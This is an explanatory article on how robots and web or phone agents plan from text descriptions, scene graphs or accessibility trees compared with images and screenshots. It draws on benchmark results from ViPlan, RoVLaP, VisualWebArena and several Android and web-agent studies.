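When a robot plans from a description, a single wrong fact in it can ruin the plan. But if a model can reliably read the relevant facts from the image, planning from a description can work much better than planning from the image directly. ViPlan, a benchmark that tests both methods with the same models, found that planning from descriptions succeeded far more often than planning from images on one kind of task and far less often on another.

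### From a misread fact to a wrong action

Suppose a robot has to take the red mug from the kitchen counter to the sink. Planning software often represents a scene as a list of facts that are true or false, such as "the mug is on the counter" and "the gripper is empty". Every action has preconditions, which must be true before the robot performs it, and effects, which the action makes true. To grasp the mug, the robot must be within reach of it and have an empty gripper. A symbolic planner, which is a search program and not a language model, looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the listed facts to the goal.

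If the list wrongly shows the mug in the gripper, the planner will leave out the grasp, and the robot will arrive at the sink without it. If the list wrongly describes the gripper as full, the planner may instruct the robot to put down an object it isn't holding. In both cases the plan follows correctly from the list, so a better planner wouldn't help.

Small error rates add up quickly. Suppose ten facts describe the scene, and the captioner gets each one right 97% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are right is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74%. If the robot needs a fully correct state before each of eight actions, the chance that all eight states are correct is 0.97⁸⁰, or about 9%.

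The robot rarely needs every fact counted in this calculation. Once it has found the mug, for example, the mug's color no longer matters. If only three of the ten facts matter at each step, the chance of getting through all eight steps without a harmful error rises to 0.97²⁴, or about 48%.

Errors also tend to occur together. A captioner that mistakes a reflection for coffee will probably do so in every image from that angle. In the extreme case, where it makes the same mistakes at all eight steps, the chance that every state is correct is 74% instead of 9%, because the same average number of errors is concentrated in fewer runs.

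A robot can also recover by looking again. If it had three independent readings of each fact, the majority would be right 99.7% of the time and the chance of eight correct states would be about 81%, but three looks at the same reflection aren't independent. A new viewpoint helps more, as does the result of an action, since a gripper that closes on nothing shows that the mug isn't there.

### Choosing actions or filling in facts

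PaLM-E, which Google researchers presented in 2023, gave the planner image embeddings instead of a description. Its input mixed them with word embeddings, as LLaVA's does. The model wrote the steps of a plan in words, and separate controllers turned the steps into movements. The researchers argued that text alone doesn't convey enough about how a scene is laid out. A model like this can still misread the image, and there is no list of facts to check for the mistake.

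Testing the same model with each input helps show which one leads to better plans. *ViPlan* (Merler, Dainese and colleagues, 2025) did this with multimodal models in two roles.

In the direct role, the model receives an image, the goal, the available actions and a record of what the robot has already tried. It then chooses an action or writes a whole plan. The robot performs only the first action of a plan before the model plans again from a new image.

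In the symbolic role, the model answers yes-no questions about the image, such as "Is the agent holding a bowl?", which researchers call grounding. The answers fill in a list of facts for a symbolic planner called Fast Downward. The model answers questions about each action's preconditions before the action and about its effects afterwards. If an answer conflicts with what the plan requires, the model goes through the full list again and Fast Downward makes a new plan.

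The symbolic route resembles a caption pipeline, but its description covers every fact the planner can use, while a caption may omit some. The planner is a search program, so it doesn't make logical errors. The result therefore depends almost entirely on whether the facts in the description are correct.

The benchmark has 75 tasks in each of two settings, divided equally into simple, medium and hard. In Blocksworld, the model has to rearrange three to six colored blocks standing in columns, and it can move a block only if nothing is on top of it. Every block is visible. In the household setting, a simulated robot with one arm does chores such as sorting books, locking windows and putting away groceries. Many objects are out of view or inside closed furniture, and actions occasionally fail.

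Merler and colleagues tried 21 open models and ran the full benchmark on the best five. These success rates come from a later revision of the benchmark, which also tested newer models such as GPT-5.2:

| Tasks | Blocksworld, direct (%) | Blocksworld, symbolic (%) | Household, direct (%) | Household, symbolic (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 22 | 67 | 58 | 11 |
| Medium | 6 | 47 | 27 | 1 |
| Hard | 1 | 24 | 18 | 3 |
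| All | 9 | 46 | 34 | 5 |

Averaged over both settings, the two routes perform almost equally, at 22% for the direct route and 25% for the symbolic one. GPT-5.2, which wasn't among the five models, followed the same pattern. It solved 69% of Blocksworld tasks by the symbolic route and 13% directly, but 5% of household tasks by the symbolic route and 55% directly.

Merler and colleagues note that an earlier study, of a system called DKPROMPT, found the opposite on five household tasks, reporting a large advantage for the symbolic route. In that study, however, only the symbolic system could replan when something went wrong, whereas in *ViPlan* the direct planner can too.

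### Why the symbolic route wins in Blocksworld

The stronger models could read the blocks almost perfectly. For each of three models, this table gives the percentage of yes-no questions answered correctly, followed by the percentage of tasks solved by the symbolic route:

| Model | Simple | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-38B | 100 / 100 | 99 / 88 | 98 / 60 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 98 / 72 | 98 / 36 | 96 / 0 |
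| Gemma 3 27B | 96 / 20 | 93 / 0 | 93 / 0 |

On the simple tasks, one model solves every task and another solves a fifth of them, although their accuracy differs by about four points. A benchmark with one question per image would give these models nearly equal scores.

A single attempt requires up to 120 answers. If all of them had to be right and errors were independent, 98% accuracy would produce a success rate of only 9%, far below InternVL3.5's 60% on the hard tasks. Many attempts need fewer answers, and no move depends on some of the answers the model has to give, such as which columns are to the left or right of others.

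Models can be less accurate on the facts that matter for planning than their average accuracy suggests. Every move depends on whether a block is at the top of its column, and models got this question wrong most often, with some doing little better than chance. Merler and colleagues point out that a program could work out the answer from which blocks rest on which others, without asking the model.

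The same models failed at direct planning mainly because they kept choosing impossible moves. In one example, the model made one successful move and then repeatedly tried to move blocks that had others on top of them or were already in the right column. InternVL3.5 could answer nearly every question about where the blocks were, so its image embeddings must have contained the information needed to plan. It failed to use that information when choosing a sequence of moves.

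Stronger reasoning can reduce this problem. When told to reason before writing a plan, GPT-4.1 solved 48% of the Blocksworld tasks directly, up from 11%. It solved 75% by the symbolic route. The five open models gained much less from the same instruction, rising from 7% to 10% on average. Newer reasoning models may therefore be much better at direct planning in Blocksworld, even if their vision hasn't improved.

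On the household tasks, asking the open models to reason before planning lowered their average from 39% to 23%, partly because Qwen3-VL-32B sometimes repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. Giving it four times as many tokens raised the average only to 26%.

The symbolic route also worked well in Blocksworld when actions were unreliable. Merler and colleagues ran a version in which every move had a 10% chance of failing, and success rates stayed about the same. When a model can read the scene reliably, it only needs to check the result of each action to notice a failed move and try again.

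### Why it loses in the household

The household questions were much harder. The five models answered between 46% and 80% of them correctly, depending on the model and task difficulty. A model with 80% accuracy has an 11% chance of getting ten independent facts all right. Even the best models scored below 90% on questions about whether an object was open, within reach or next to another object.

The image doesn't clearly show whether some of these facts are true. A book 20 centimeters from a lamp could count as next to it or not, and a photograph may not show whether an arm can reach a shelf. The model can only answer yes or no for each fact, and the planner treats its answer as certain. In *CaptionQA*, captions also lost the most information on robot scenes, but mainly by leaving details out.

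A wrong answer about a precondition can stop the robot. The planner may never attempt a necessary action because the model wrongly reports a precondition as unmet, or it may repeatedly attempt an impossible action because the model wrongly reports one as met. In one household task, the robot had to make sure two windows were open. The model reported that an open window was closed because its panes lined up with the frame, so the planner issued a command to open it, which was impossible.

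Looking again after a failed action doesn't help. The scene is unchanged, so the camera takes the same picture, and Merler and colleagues had set the models to give the same answer to the same input. When the questions included a note about the failed action and the answers that had led to it, the average success rate in the household rose only from 4% to 5%.

With the direct route, the model doesn't need to establish each fact before it acts. If it tries to open a window that is already open, it can detect the failure and try something else. Failed attempts are harmless in the simulator, which rejects impossible actions and leaves everything unchanged, but a real robot can't undo an attempt to pour milk into a full mug.

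With InternVL3.5-38B, much of the direct planner's success in the household evidently came from the text it received and from general knowledge about chores, rather than from image details that the list of facts lacked. Merler and colleagues tested this by replacing every image with a blank one. The model's direct success rate fell from 16% to 4% in Blocksworld but stayed at 24% in the household. Without the images, it rose from 44% to 64% on the simple household tasks and fell from 20% to 0% on the hard ones. Each of these groups has only 25 tasks, so the individual changes are uncertain.

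In the household setting, the simulator gave both planners correct facts about objects the camera couldn't see. The direct planner received them as text, and the symbolic planner received them as entries in its list. This kept the comparison fair, but it also meant that neither had to search for hidden objects, so we can't infer from the 34% and 5% how well either planner would do with only a camera.

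### What a plain statement hides

A yes-or-no answer also leaves out the model's confidence. The sentence "The robot is holding the book" is the same whether the model gave it a probability of 55% or 99%.

Losing that information can make a report worse than useless. Take the earlier example of a robot carrying mugs, half of them full, where going fast with a full mug has a penalty of 10 and going carefully always has a penalty of 1. Suppose a report on whether the mug is full is right 80% of the time. A robot that knows this should carry every mug carefully, for a penalty of 1. A robot that treats the report as certain will go fast whenever the report is "empty", and its average penalty is

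$$0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 0.2 \times 10 = 1.5$$

The robot would do better to ignore the description. A model that plans directly from image embeddings can also act on one interpretation as if it were certain, so having the image doesn't solve this problem by itself.

### Planning for every likely state

Azran, Navat and Keren (2026), in *Bridging Learned Visual Perception and Symbolic Belief-Space Planning via Probabilistic Grounding*, describe a system called RoVLaP that keeps the uncertainty and plans around it. As in *ViPlan*'s symbolic route, a multimodal model answers a question about each fact, but here it can also answer "unknown". RoVLaP doesn't just take the model's answer. It reads the probabilities that the model gives to each possible answer as its next token, and computes

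$$p = \frac{p_{\text{yes}}}{p_{\text{yes}} + p_{\text{no}}}$$

If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.72 and "no" 0.08, then $p$ is 0.9. If "unknown" is the most likely answer, RoVLaP sets $p$ to 0.5.

The system keeps a running probability $b$ for each fact and updates it after every image:

$$\log\frac{b_{\text{new}}}{1-b_{\text{new}}} = \log\frac{b}{1-b} + \log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Adding these logarithms is the same as multiplying odds. Suppose RoVLaP starts with no information about whether the robot is holding the book, so $b$ is 0.5 and the odds are 1 to 1. A reading of 0.9 has odds of 9 to 1, and a reading of 0.8 has odds of 4 to 1. After both, the odds are 36 to 1, or a probability of 0.97. If the second reading had been 0.2, the odds would have dropped to 2.25 to 1, or 0.69. Images that don't show the book give a reading of 0.5, which leaves the estimate unchanged.

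RoVLaP then works out which complete states of the scene are likely. It multiplies the probabilities of the individual facts, which assumes the facts are independent, and rules out impossible combinations. Starting with the most likely state, it keeps adding states until their total probability reaches a chosen threshold.

Suppose there is a 0.7 chance that a bowl is inside a closed cabinet and a 0.9 chance that the gripper is empty. The four possible states have probabilities of 0.63, 0.27, 0.07 and 0.03. With a threshold of 0.85, RoVLaP keeps the first two, which total 0.9. Its plan can rely on the gripper being empty, but it has to work whether or not the bowl is in the cabinet.

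RoVLaP uses an existing planner to find one sequence of actions that works from several possible starting states. In a task like this, it had the robot open the cabinet first, then get the bowl and take it to the sink, which works whether or not the bowl is in the cabinet. The direct planner had the robot try to grasp the bowl as if it were within reach, and the grasp failed.

In another task, a radio behind the gripper made it look as though the robot was already holding a book. The plan from the ordinary symbolic method was based on this error and sent the robot to the shelf to put the book down. RoVLaP's plan had the robot try to put the book down, then go to get it and try again, which covered both possibilities.

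That plan works because trying to put down a book you aren't holding does no harm. But if the task is to add milk to a mug that might be full or empty, no fixed sequence of actions is right in both cases. When RoVLaP can't find a plan that covers enough states, it lowers the threshold until it can, which here would mean planning for the more likely state. It would be better to take a closer look at the mug, and Azran and colleagues intend to add actions for gathering information.

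The robot keeps taking images as it carries out the plan. RoVLaP replans if the states it planned for become too improbable, if the next action is no longer safe in all of them, or if the plan ends without reaching the goal. One contrary reading usually doesn't trigger a new plan, which matters because a multimodal model's answers can change a lot between images.

Azran and colleagues prove that enough images of an unchanging scene will eventually bring the true state into the set of states that the plan covers. By their formula, four images are enough for ten facts if each fact is visible in half of the images, the threshold is 0.9, and the model gives the right answer a probability of at least 0.8 whenever the fact is visible. However, the proof requires the model to favor the right answer every time it can see the fact, and it did not do so for the radio. If the model gives a false fact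 a probability of 0.9 in three similar images, RoVLaP's estimate rises to 99.9%, although the later images contain no new evidence.

### How well RoVLaP works

Azran and colleagues tested RoVLaP on *ViPlan*'s household tasks with GPT-4.1, and removed the privileged information. The number of tasks solved, in brackets, follows from the percentages they report and the number of tasks of each kind in *ViPlan*:

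| Tasks | Direct | Single symbolic state | RoVLaP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (15) | 20.0% (3) | 40.0% (6) | 86.7% (13) |
| Medium (14) | 7.1% (1) | 21.4% (3) | 57.1% (8) |
| Hard (9) | 33.3% (3) | 0.0% (0) | 66.7% (6) |

In total, RoVLaP solved 27 of the 38 tasks, the ordinary symbolic route solved 9, and the direct route solved 7. Azran and colleagues also report relative gains, including a 704% improvement over direct planning on medium tasks, where RoVLaP solved eight tasks and direct planning solved one. The sample is small, but RoVLaP's lead of 18 tasks over the symbolic route is too large to attribute to chance.

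The selection of tasks is a bigger concern. Azran and colleagues kept only 8 of the 16 groups of tasks, because on the others the planning software sometimes ran without ever returning a plan or reporting failure. They didn't choose the groups by how well RoVLaP did, but a planner that never finishes is still a failure for anyone using the robot. If every excluded task counted as a failure, RoVLaP would have solved 27 of 75 tasks, or 36%.

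It isn't clear how much of the improvement comes from planning for several states at once. On simple tasks, RoVLaP's first plan was valid 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the ordinary symbolic route. The two were equal on medium tasks (50%) and hard tasks (22%), yet RoVLaP went on to solve many more of them. The benefit there must have come after the first plan, perhaps from combining evidence across images or from keeping a good plan after one bad reading. Testing the running probabilities with an ordinary planner would help to separate these explanations.

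The privileged information may also have contributed a lot to the earlier success of direct planning. GPT-4.1 had solved 88% of *ViPlan*'s simple household tasks and 52% of the medium ones with that information, compared with 20% and 7% without it in Azran and colleagues' tests. Removing the information may not explain the whole drop, because Azran and colleagues also used fewer kinds of task and changed some of the rules for actions.

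In a caption pipeline, the captioner could also attach a probability to each statement. The text-only language model would then have to plan sensibly with those probabilities, whereas RoVLaP uses a search program for that step.

### Scene graphs that models write

Many robot systems use a scene graph, which lists the objects in a scene, their states and the relations between them. "Mug, full, on counter" could be one entry. A scene graph can be written as text, so a text-only language model can plan from it.

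*Embodied Agent Interface* (Li, Zhao et al., 2024) compared scene graphs with images in simulated household tasks. Llama 3, a text-only model, produced a successful sequence of actions 11.1% of the time from scene graphs. LLaVA, which used Llama 3 as its language model, succeeded 2.5% of the time from images and 11.0% when it had both. The scene graphs came from the simulator, so they contained no perception errors.

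In another experiment, multimodal models wrote the graphs from images, and a language model used them to break a task into subgoals. None of the three models invented objects, but they differed greatly in how often they got the objects' states and relations wrong:

| Model that wrote the graph | Wrong states and relations (%) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8 | 75.0 |
| ChatGPT-4 | 20 | 50.0 |
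| LLaVA-Vicuna-13B | 83 | 12.5 |

The success rates are consistent with six, four and one out of eight cases, so the exact numbers mean little. Their order is expected, and these models are now more than two years old. There is no score for a correct graph on the same cases, so the language model itself may have caused some of the failures.

Graphs can also leave out relations that are true. *Vision Language Models Cannot Plan, but Can They Formalize?* (2025) compares several ways of turning an image into a problem for a symbolic planner. In one, the model writes a caption covering details such as the types and number of objects, then writes the problem with the image still available. In another, it writes a scene graph and translates that into the problem. To reduce omissions, two other methods start from a list of every possible relation between the objects, and one of them has the model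 cross out those that are false. The list gets long because each type of relation needs an entry for every pair of objects.

Writing a description can help even when the planning model also has the image. *MomaGraph* (2025) reports that in household tasks such as opening a window or getting clean boiled water, GPT-5 often chose wrong actions or missed steps when it planned directly from images. Writing a scene graph for the task before planning led to correct and complete plans. *MomaGraph* also introduces its own model, which may account for part of the improvement. The result still fits *ViPlan*'s finding in Blocksworld that a model can read a scene correctly and then plan badly from it. Putting the relevant facts into words first may make them easier for the model to use.

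The standard agent in *EmbodiedBench* (2025), a benchmark for robots and similar agents, also begins each round of planning by describing the current image in writing. It then reviews what it has done so far, makes a plan, and replans from the latest state if an action fails. It works mainly from the current image because multimodal models had trouble understanding several past images at once.

A failed plan can also help identify which fact is wrong. *SCOPE* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) used failed plans to repair faulty scene graphs. A language model had invented the scenes, and its graphs often lacked necessary details, such as whether a cabinet can be opened. Several planning systems received the same faulty graphs and 300 instructions. A language model planning by itself succeeded on 27.0% of the instructions, while DELTA, which breaks the task into parts and passes each to a symbolic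 planner, succeeded on 46.3%.

SCOPE succeeded on 70.7%. When its symbolic planner can't find a plan, SCOPE works out which precondition is missing, adds it to the graph and tries again. This is reasonable for producing training data from imaginary scenes, where a cabinet can be made to open if the task requires it. A robot in a real kitchen can't do the same, because adding "the mug is empty" to its description doesn't empty the mug, but it could use the missing precondition to decide what to look at next.

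Li and colleagues also used SCOPE's data to train a text-only model with 7 billion parameters, then tested it on scene graphs taken directly from a simulator. These graphs had no perception errors, but the model still failed 111 of 300 tasks. In 67 of those failures, it left out part of the instruction or made a mistake of logic or meaning.

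## Do agents that operate websites and phones need to see the screen?

Agents can do many tasks on websites and phones without a screenshot, because the software stores much of what appears on the screen as text. In tests that compare agents with and without screenshots, adding them usually raises the success rate. The gain is a few points on everyday phone tasks and larger on tasks that depend on pictures or layout.

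### One shopping task, four inputs

*VisualWebArena* (Koh, Lo and colleagues, 2024) contains 910 tasks for a shopping site, a classified-ads site and a copy of Reddit. In one, the user supplies a photograph of a man and writes "Add something like what the man is wearing to my wish list." To pass, the agent has to add a green polo shirt.

The most basic input is the page's HTML, the code from which the browser builds the page. It contains the product names, prices, search box and wish-list buttons, but for a picture it may contain little more than an image file's address. An agent with only the HTML can operate the shop, but it can't tell what the man in the picture is wearing.

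An accessibility tree is a shorter version of the same page. The browser builds it from the page's code for screen readers, which read pages aloud to people who can't see them. It lists the page's elements with their roles, names and states, such as a button named "Add to Wish List". In *VisualWebArena*, every element also has a number, and the agent acts by writing a command such as "click [42]". The tree doesn't describe the man's shirt either.

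The third option is to add captions. A vision model describes the user's photograph and every picture on the page. Software then inserts the descriptions of the page's pictures into the tree as alt text, the field where a web designer can describe an image. If the photograph's caption is "a man in a green polo shirt", the agent can search for that kind of shirt and compare the captions of the results, but it can't do this if the caption is "a man standing on a golf course", which leaves out the shirt. These captions are question-blind, like the ones in the tests of agent memory.

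With a screenshot, a multimodal model can compare the man's shirt with the products directly, but it still has to indicate where to click. Koh and colleagues used Set-of-Marks, a method in which software draws a numbered box around every element the agent can click or type in, so the model only has to give a number.

Most steps in this task don't depend on which input the agent has. Searching, opening a product page and adding the product to the wish list all rely on labels that are already text. The agent needs visual information only to work out what the man is wearing and which product resembles it.

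### What captions and screenshots added in 2024

Koh and colleagues tested GPT-4 Turbo as a text-only agent and GPT-4V, its multimodal counterpart, with screenshots. The captions came from BLIP-2. These are percentages of tasks completed:

| Input | Classifieds | Reddit | Shopping | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accessibility tree | 5.6 | 4.8 | 9.2 | 7.3 |
| Tree and captions | 8.6 | 8.6 | 16.7 | 12.7 |
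| Tree, captions and screenshot | 8.1 | 12.4 | 19.7 | 15.1 |
| Numbered screenshot and captions | 9.8 | 17.1 | 19.3 | 16.4 |
| People | 91.1 | 87.1 | 88.4 | 88.7 |

The captions raised the number of completed tasks from 66 to 116 out of 910, and adding a screenshot raised it to 137. So captions from a fairly weak model provided about 70% of the total gain. The screenshot added only 21 tasks, few enough that chance could explain some of the difference. The screenshot helped most on Reddit, where memes and charts appear close together on the page, and made no real difference on the classifieds site.

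All the multimodal agents also had the captions, so the experiment measures the effect of adding a screenshot to the captions, not of replacing the captions with a screenshot.

Captions didn't help Llama 2, which could hardly operate the sites. It completed 10 tasks without captions and 6 with them. GPT-4 completed 66 tasks without any pictures, which is more surprising because Koh and colleagues designed every task to need vision. Part of the explanation may be that shops often state in words what their pictures show. For example, one task is to buy the cheapest red blanket in a category, and the automatic check looks for the word "Red" in the order, so the color was stored as text somewhere on the site.

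### Where the benchmark stands in 2026

Success rates on *VisualWebArena* have more than tripled. *PANDO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) reports 58.3% on all 910 tasks, which is still 30 points below people. Its agent builds a library of rules and reusable routines as it works. An earlier system, SGV, rose from 45% to 54% when its developers added a model that checks the agent's work. Neither improvement came from changing how the agent perceives the page.

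Small differences between published scores may not mean much. A system called WALT scored 52.9% in its developers' tests but 45.2% when Li and colleagues ran it.

Caption pipelines have improved too. *WebChallenger* (Hwang, Zhang and Padwal, 2026) uses the language model GLM-4-32B to choose actions and a 4-billion-parameter vision model to describe pictures. It splits the page's code into sections and writes a one-sentence summary of each. The language model then picks the sections that seem relevant and extracts details from them, including the descriptions of any pictures.

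This agent completed 48.7% of the *VisualWebArena* tasks, compared with a reported 46.6% for an agent built on a fine-tuned multimodal model of about the same size, Qwen3-VL-32B.

The comparison is better evidence about the agent's design than about captions. On 165 tasks from WebArena, an earlier benchmark that doesn't require vision, GLM-4-32B scored 19.4% in a minimal agent and 58.8% in Hwang and colleagues' system. They tested each component's contribution only on those tasks, so it isn't clear how much the captions contributed on *VisualWebArena*.

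### Screen text and screenshots on a phone

*Do LLMs Need to See Everything?* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared the inputs more directly, using 75 tasks across 25 common Android apps, including Gmail-style email, Maps, Spotify and Instagram. In one condition, the agent received each screen's text and structure, taken from Android's accessibility service and converted by a program into simplified HTML. In the other, it received the same text and a screenshot. Each agent tried every task once, with a limit of ten steps.

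| Model and input | Tasks completed | Wrong choice of action | Ran out of steps | Average cost of a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, text | 20 (26.7%) | 10 | 0 | $0.09 |
| GPT-4o, text and screenshot | 24 (32.0%) | 7 | 1 | $2.46 |
| o4-mini, text | 22 (29.3%) | 7 | 3 | $0.01 |
| o4-mini, text and screenshot | 25 (33.3%) | 3 | 7 | $0.19 |

With screenshots, the two models completed only four and three more tasks, respectively. Each task was attempted only once, so chance could easily produce differences of that size. Each success also cost about 25 times as much with screenshots.

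Without a screenshot, the models more often chose the wrong action. One task was to call someone, hang up and then send an affectionate emoji. From the text alone, the agent couldn't find the red hang-up button. It typed the right emoji but didn't press "send". Another task was to search for reviews of a phone's battery and summarize them. The text contained the title of Chrome's AI-written overview but not the overview itself, so the agent kept browsing.

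With screenshots, o4-mini ran out of steps more often. Zhang and colleagues found that it tended to notice its mistakes and backtrack, which used up its ten steps. They think a higher limit would have let it finish more tasks.

In the most common failure, which affected about a third of the tasks, the accessibility service didn't return the app's full interface. The screenshot sometimes showed the model what to do next, but the agent still failed because it could only press elements that were in the text. This and similar technical failures ended 32 of GPT-4o's 75 attempts early in both conditions. Of the other 43, it completed 20 (47%) with text alone and 24 (56%) with text and a screenshot. The overall success rates therefore probably understate how much a screenshot helps when the agent can act on what it shows.

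Zhang and colleagues recommend using screen text before screenshots, partly because a screenshot can expose private messages. This privacy advantage may be smaller than it seems, because the accessibility service, when it works, also returns the text of on-screen messages and can include hidden or off-screen elements.

### What a difference of −5.8 points means

Schiepanski and Piël (2025), in *Beyond Pixels*, tested web pages one at a time. They had a person complete 18 tasks on real websites and saved each page along the way, for a total of 52. Two software engineers marked which elements would move the task forward. GPT-4o then received each page in several forms and had to name the right elements:

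| Input | Pages right (of 52) | Success (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Numbered screenshot and its accompanying text | 35 | 67.3 |
| The accompanying text alone | 32 | 61.5 |
| Plain screenshot | 1 | 1.9 |
| Full HTML | 22 | 42.3 |
| Shortened HTML | 38 | 73.1 |

Removing the screenshot but keeping its text lowered success by 5.8 points, or three pages. Schiepanski and Piël conclude that the image "contributes little", but the data don't establish that, because the 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −18.0 to +7.1 points.

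The interval includes zero, so the test didn't detect a difference, but it also didn't show that the two inputs work equally well. To show that, researchers would first have to decide how large a loss they could accept, perhaps 5 points, and then get an interval that rules out anything worse. This interval is compatible with a 7-point gain from dropping the screenshot, but also with an 18-point loss, which would be more than a quarter of the agent's successes.

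Narrowing the interval from 25 points to 10 would take about 330 test pages, since its width shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of cases. The interval may also understate the uncertainty, because pages from the same task aren't independent. The test scores single steps, so it doesn't show how errors would compound over a whole task.

With the plain screenshot, GPT-4o had to give the position of each element on the screen, and it wasn't precise enough to do so. Its score of 1.9% therefore doesn't mean that the screenshot lacked the necessary information.

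The full HTML did badly largely because 42% of the pages were too long for the model. Schiepanski and Piël's program shortens the code by merging nested elements, dropping less useful attributes and cutting sentences, while keeping every element a user can click or type in. The version in the table was among the best of 15 settings they tried on the same pages, so its lead over the screenshot could easily be luck. The finding that structure matters is more reliable. When they reduced pages to plain text and kept only the interactive elements as code, success fell to 46.2%, significantly below the shortened HTML.

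### Why text works better here than in a kitchen

In *ViPlan*'s household tasks, models often misjudged from the image whether an object was open. A web page usually stores a button's label as text, and normally stores whether a box is ticked, so a model doesn't have to recognize either from an image.

An accessibility tree is therefore more like a simulator's scene graph than like a caption. Pictures on the page are the exception. The shop's code doesn't contain the shape of a collar, so an agent without image input needs a captioner to describe it, with the usual risks of captioning.

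Text also makes actions easier. An agent can press a button by choosing "click [42]", wherever the button is on the screen, whereas a robot that has identified a mug still has to pick it up.

### Where the text falls short

How complete the text is depends on the developer. A designer can draw a hang-up button as a red icon without giving it a name, and people will still recognize it. Zhang and colleagues also found that the title box in a calendar app and the search bar in Google Books were missing from the text. They had first tried a newer version of Android, but its accessibility service couldn't retrieve detailed text from most system apps.

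Layout is harder to convey than labels. Gill, Ishmam and colleagues (2026), in *The Hard Part Comes After Search*, had agents research a topic online and then produce a document, spreadsheet or slide deck. One task asks for slides with a citation in the lower left and an image on the right with its credit underneath. The table gives the average percentage of each task's requirements that the agents met:

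| Model and input | Documents | Spreadsheets | Slides | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, tree | 36.6 | 44.4 | 31.7 | 38.0 |
| GPT-5.5, tree and screenshot | 46.2 | 48.2 | 45.3 | 46.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, tree | 21.9 | 10.0 | 12.5 | 13.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, tree and screenshot | 49.0 | 24.8 | 48.9 | 39.1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, tree | 41.1 | 18.6 | 26.1 | 26.4 |

Screenshots helped both models most with slides, where position matters most. GPT-5.5 gained only 3.8 points on spreadsheets, whose rows and columns are easier to express as text. Even with screenshots, none of these agents met all the requirements of a single task.

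Claude Opus 4.7's gain of 25.5 points probably isn't all due to information missing from the tree, because DeepSeek V4 Pro met almost twice as many requirements as Claude did from the same kind of input. Claude seems to have used the tree badly, and the screenshot may have helped make up for that.

Video and sound can be even less accessible through text. *WebArena-Pro* (Kerboua, Pesaran Zadeh and colleagues, 2026) gave agents tools to transcribe speech and extract still frames from videos. One question was whether a video about electronic components showed any soldering. The transcript didn't mention it, but two of the frames showed a soldering iron, so the agent answered correctly.

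On 43 tasks that depended on audio or video, Gemini 3.1 Pro completed 13 when tools converted the recordings to text and frames, 15 when it received the recordings directly, and one when it had neither. The conversion preserved most of what these tasks needed, although the model failed more than half of them with either method.

The code an agent can read sometimes leaves out things that appear on the screen. A page can embed another site's content in a frame, and the browser's security rules can prevent a program from reading the code inside it. Drawing tools and games often use a canvas, an area that the page paints directly, so the code has no separate elements for the shapes in it. A screenshot shows the frame's content and the shapes, but an agent that can act only on numbered elements from the page's code still can't click them.

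Some agents click on screen coordinates, so they don't depend on the page's code. *WebFovea* (2026) lists Anthropic's and Google's computer-use systems among these vision-based agents. The remaining difficulty, according to the paper's full title, is that the click can be wrong even when the model is right.
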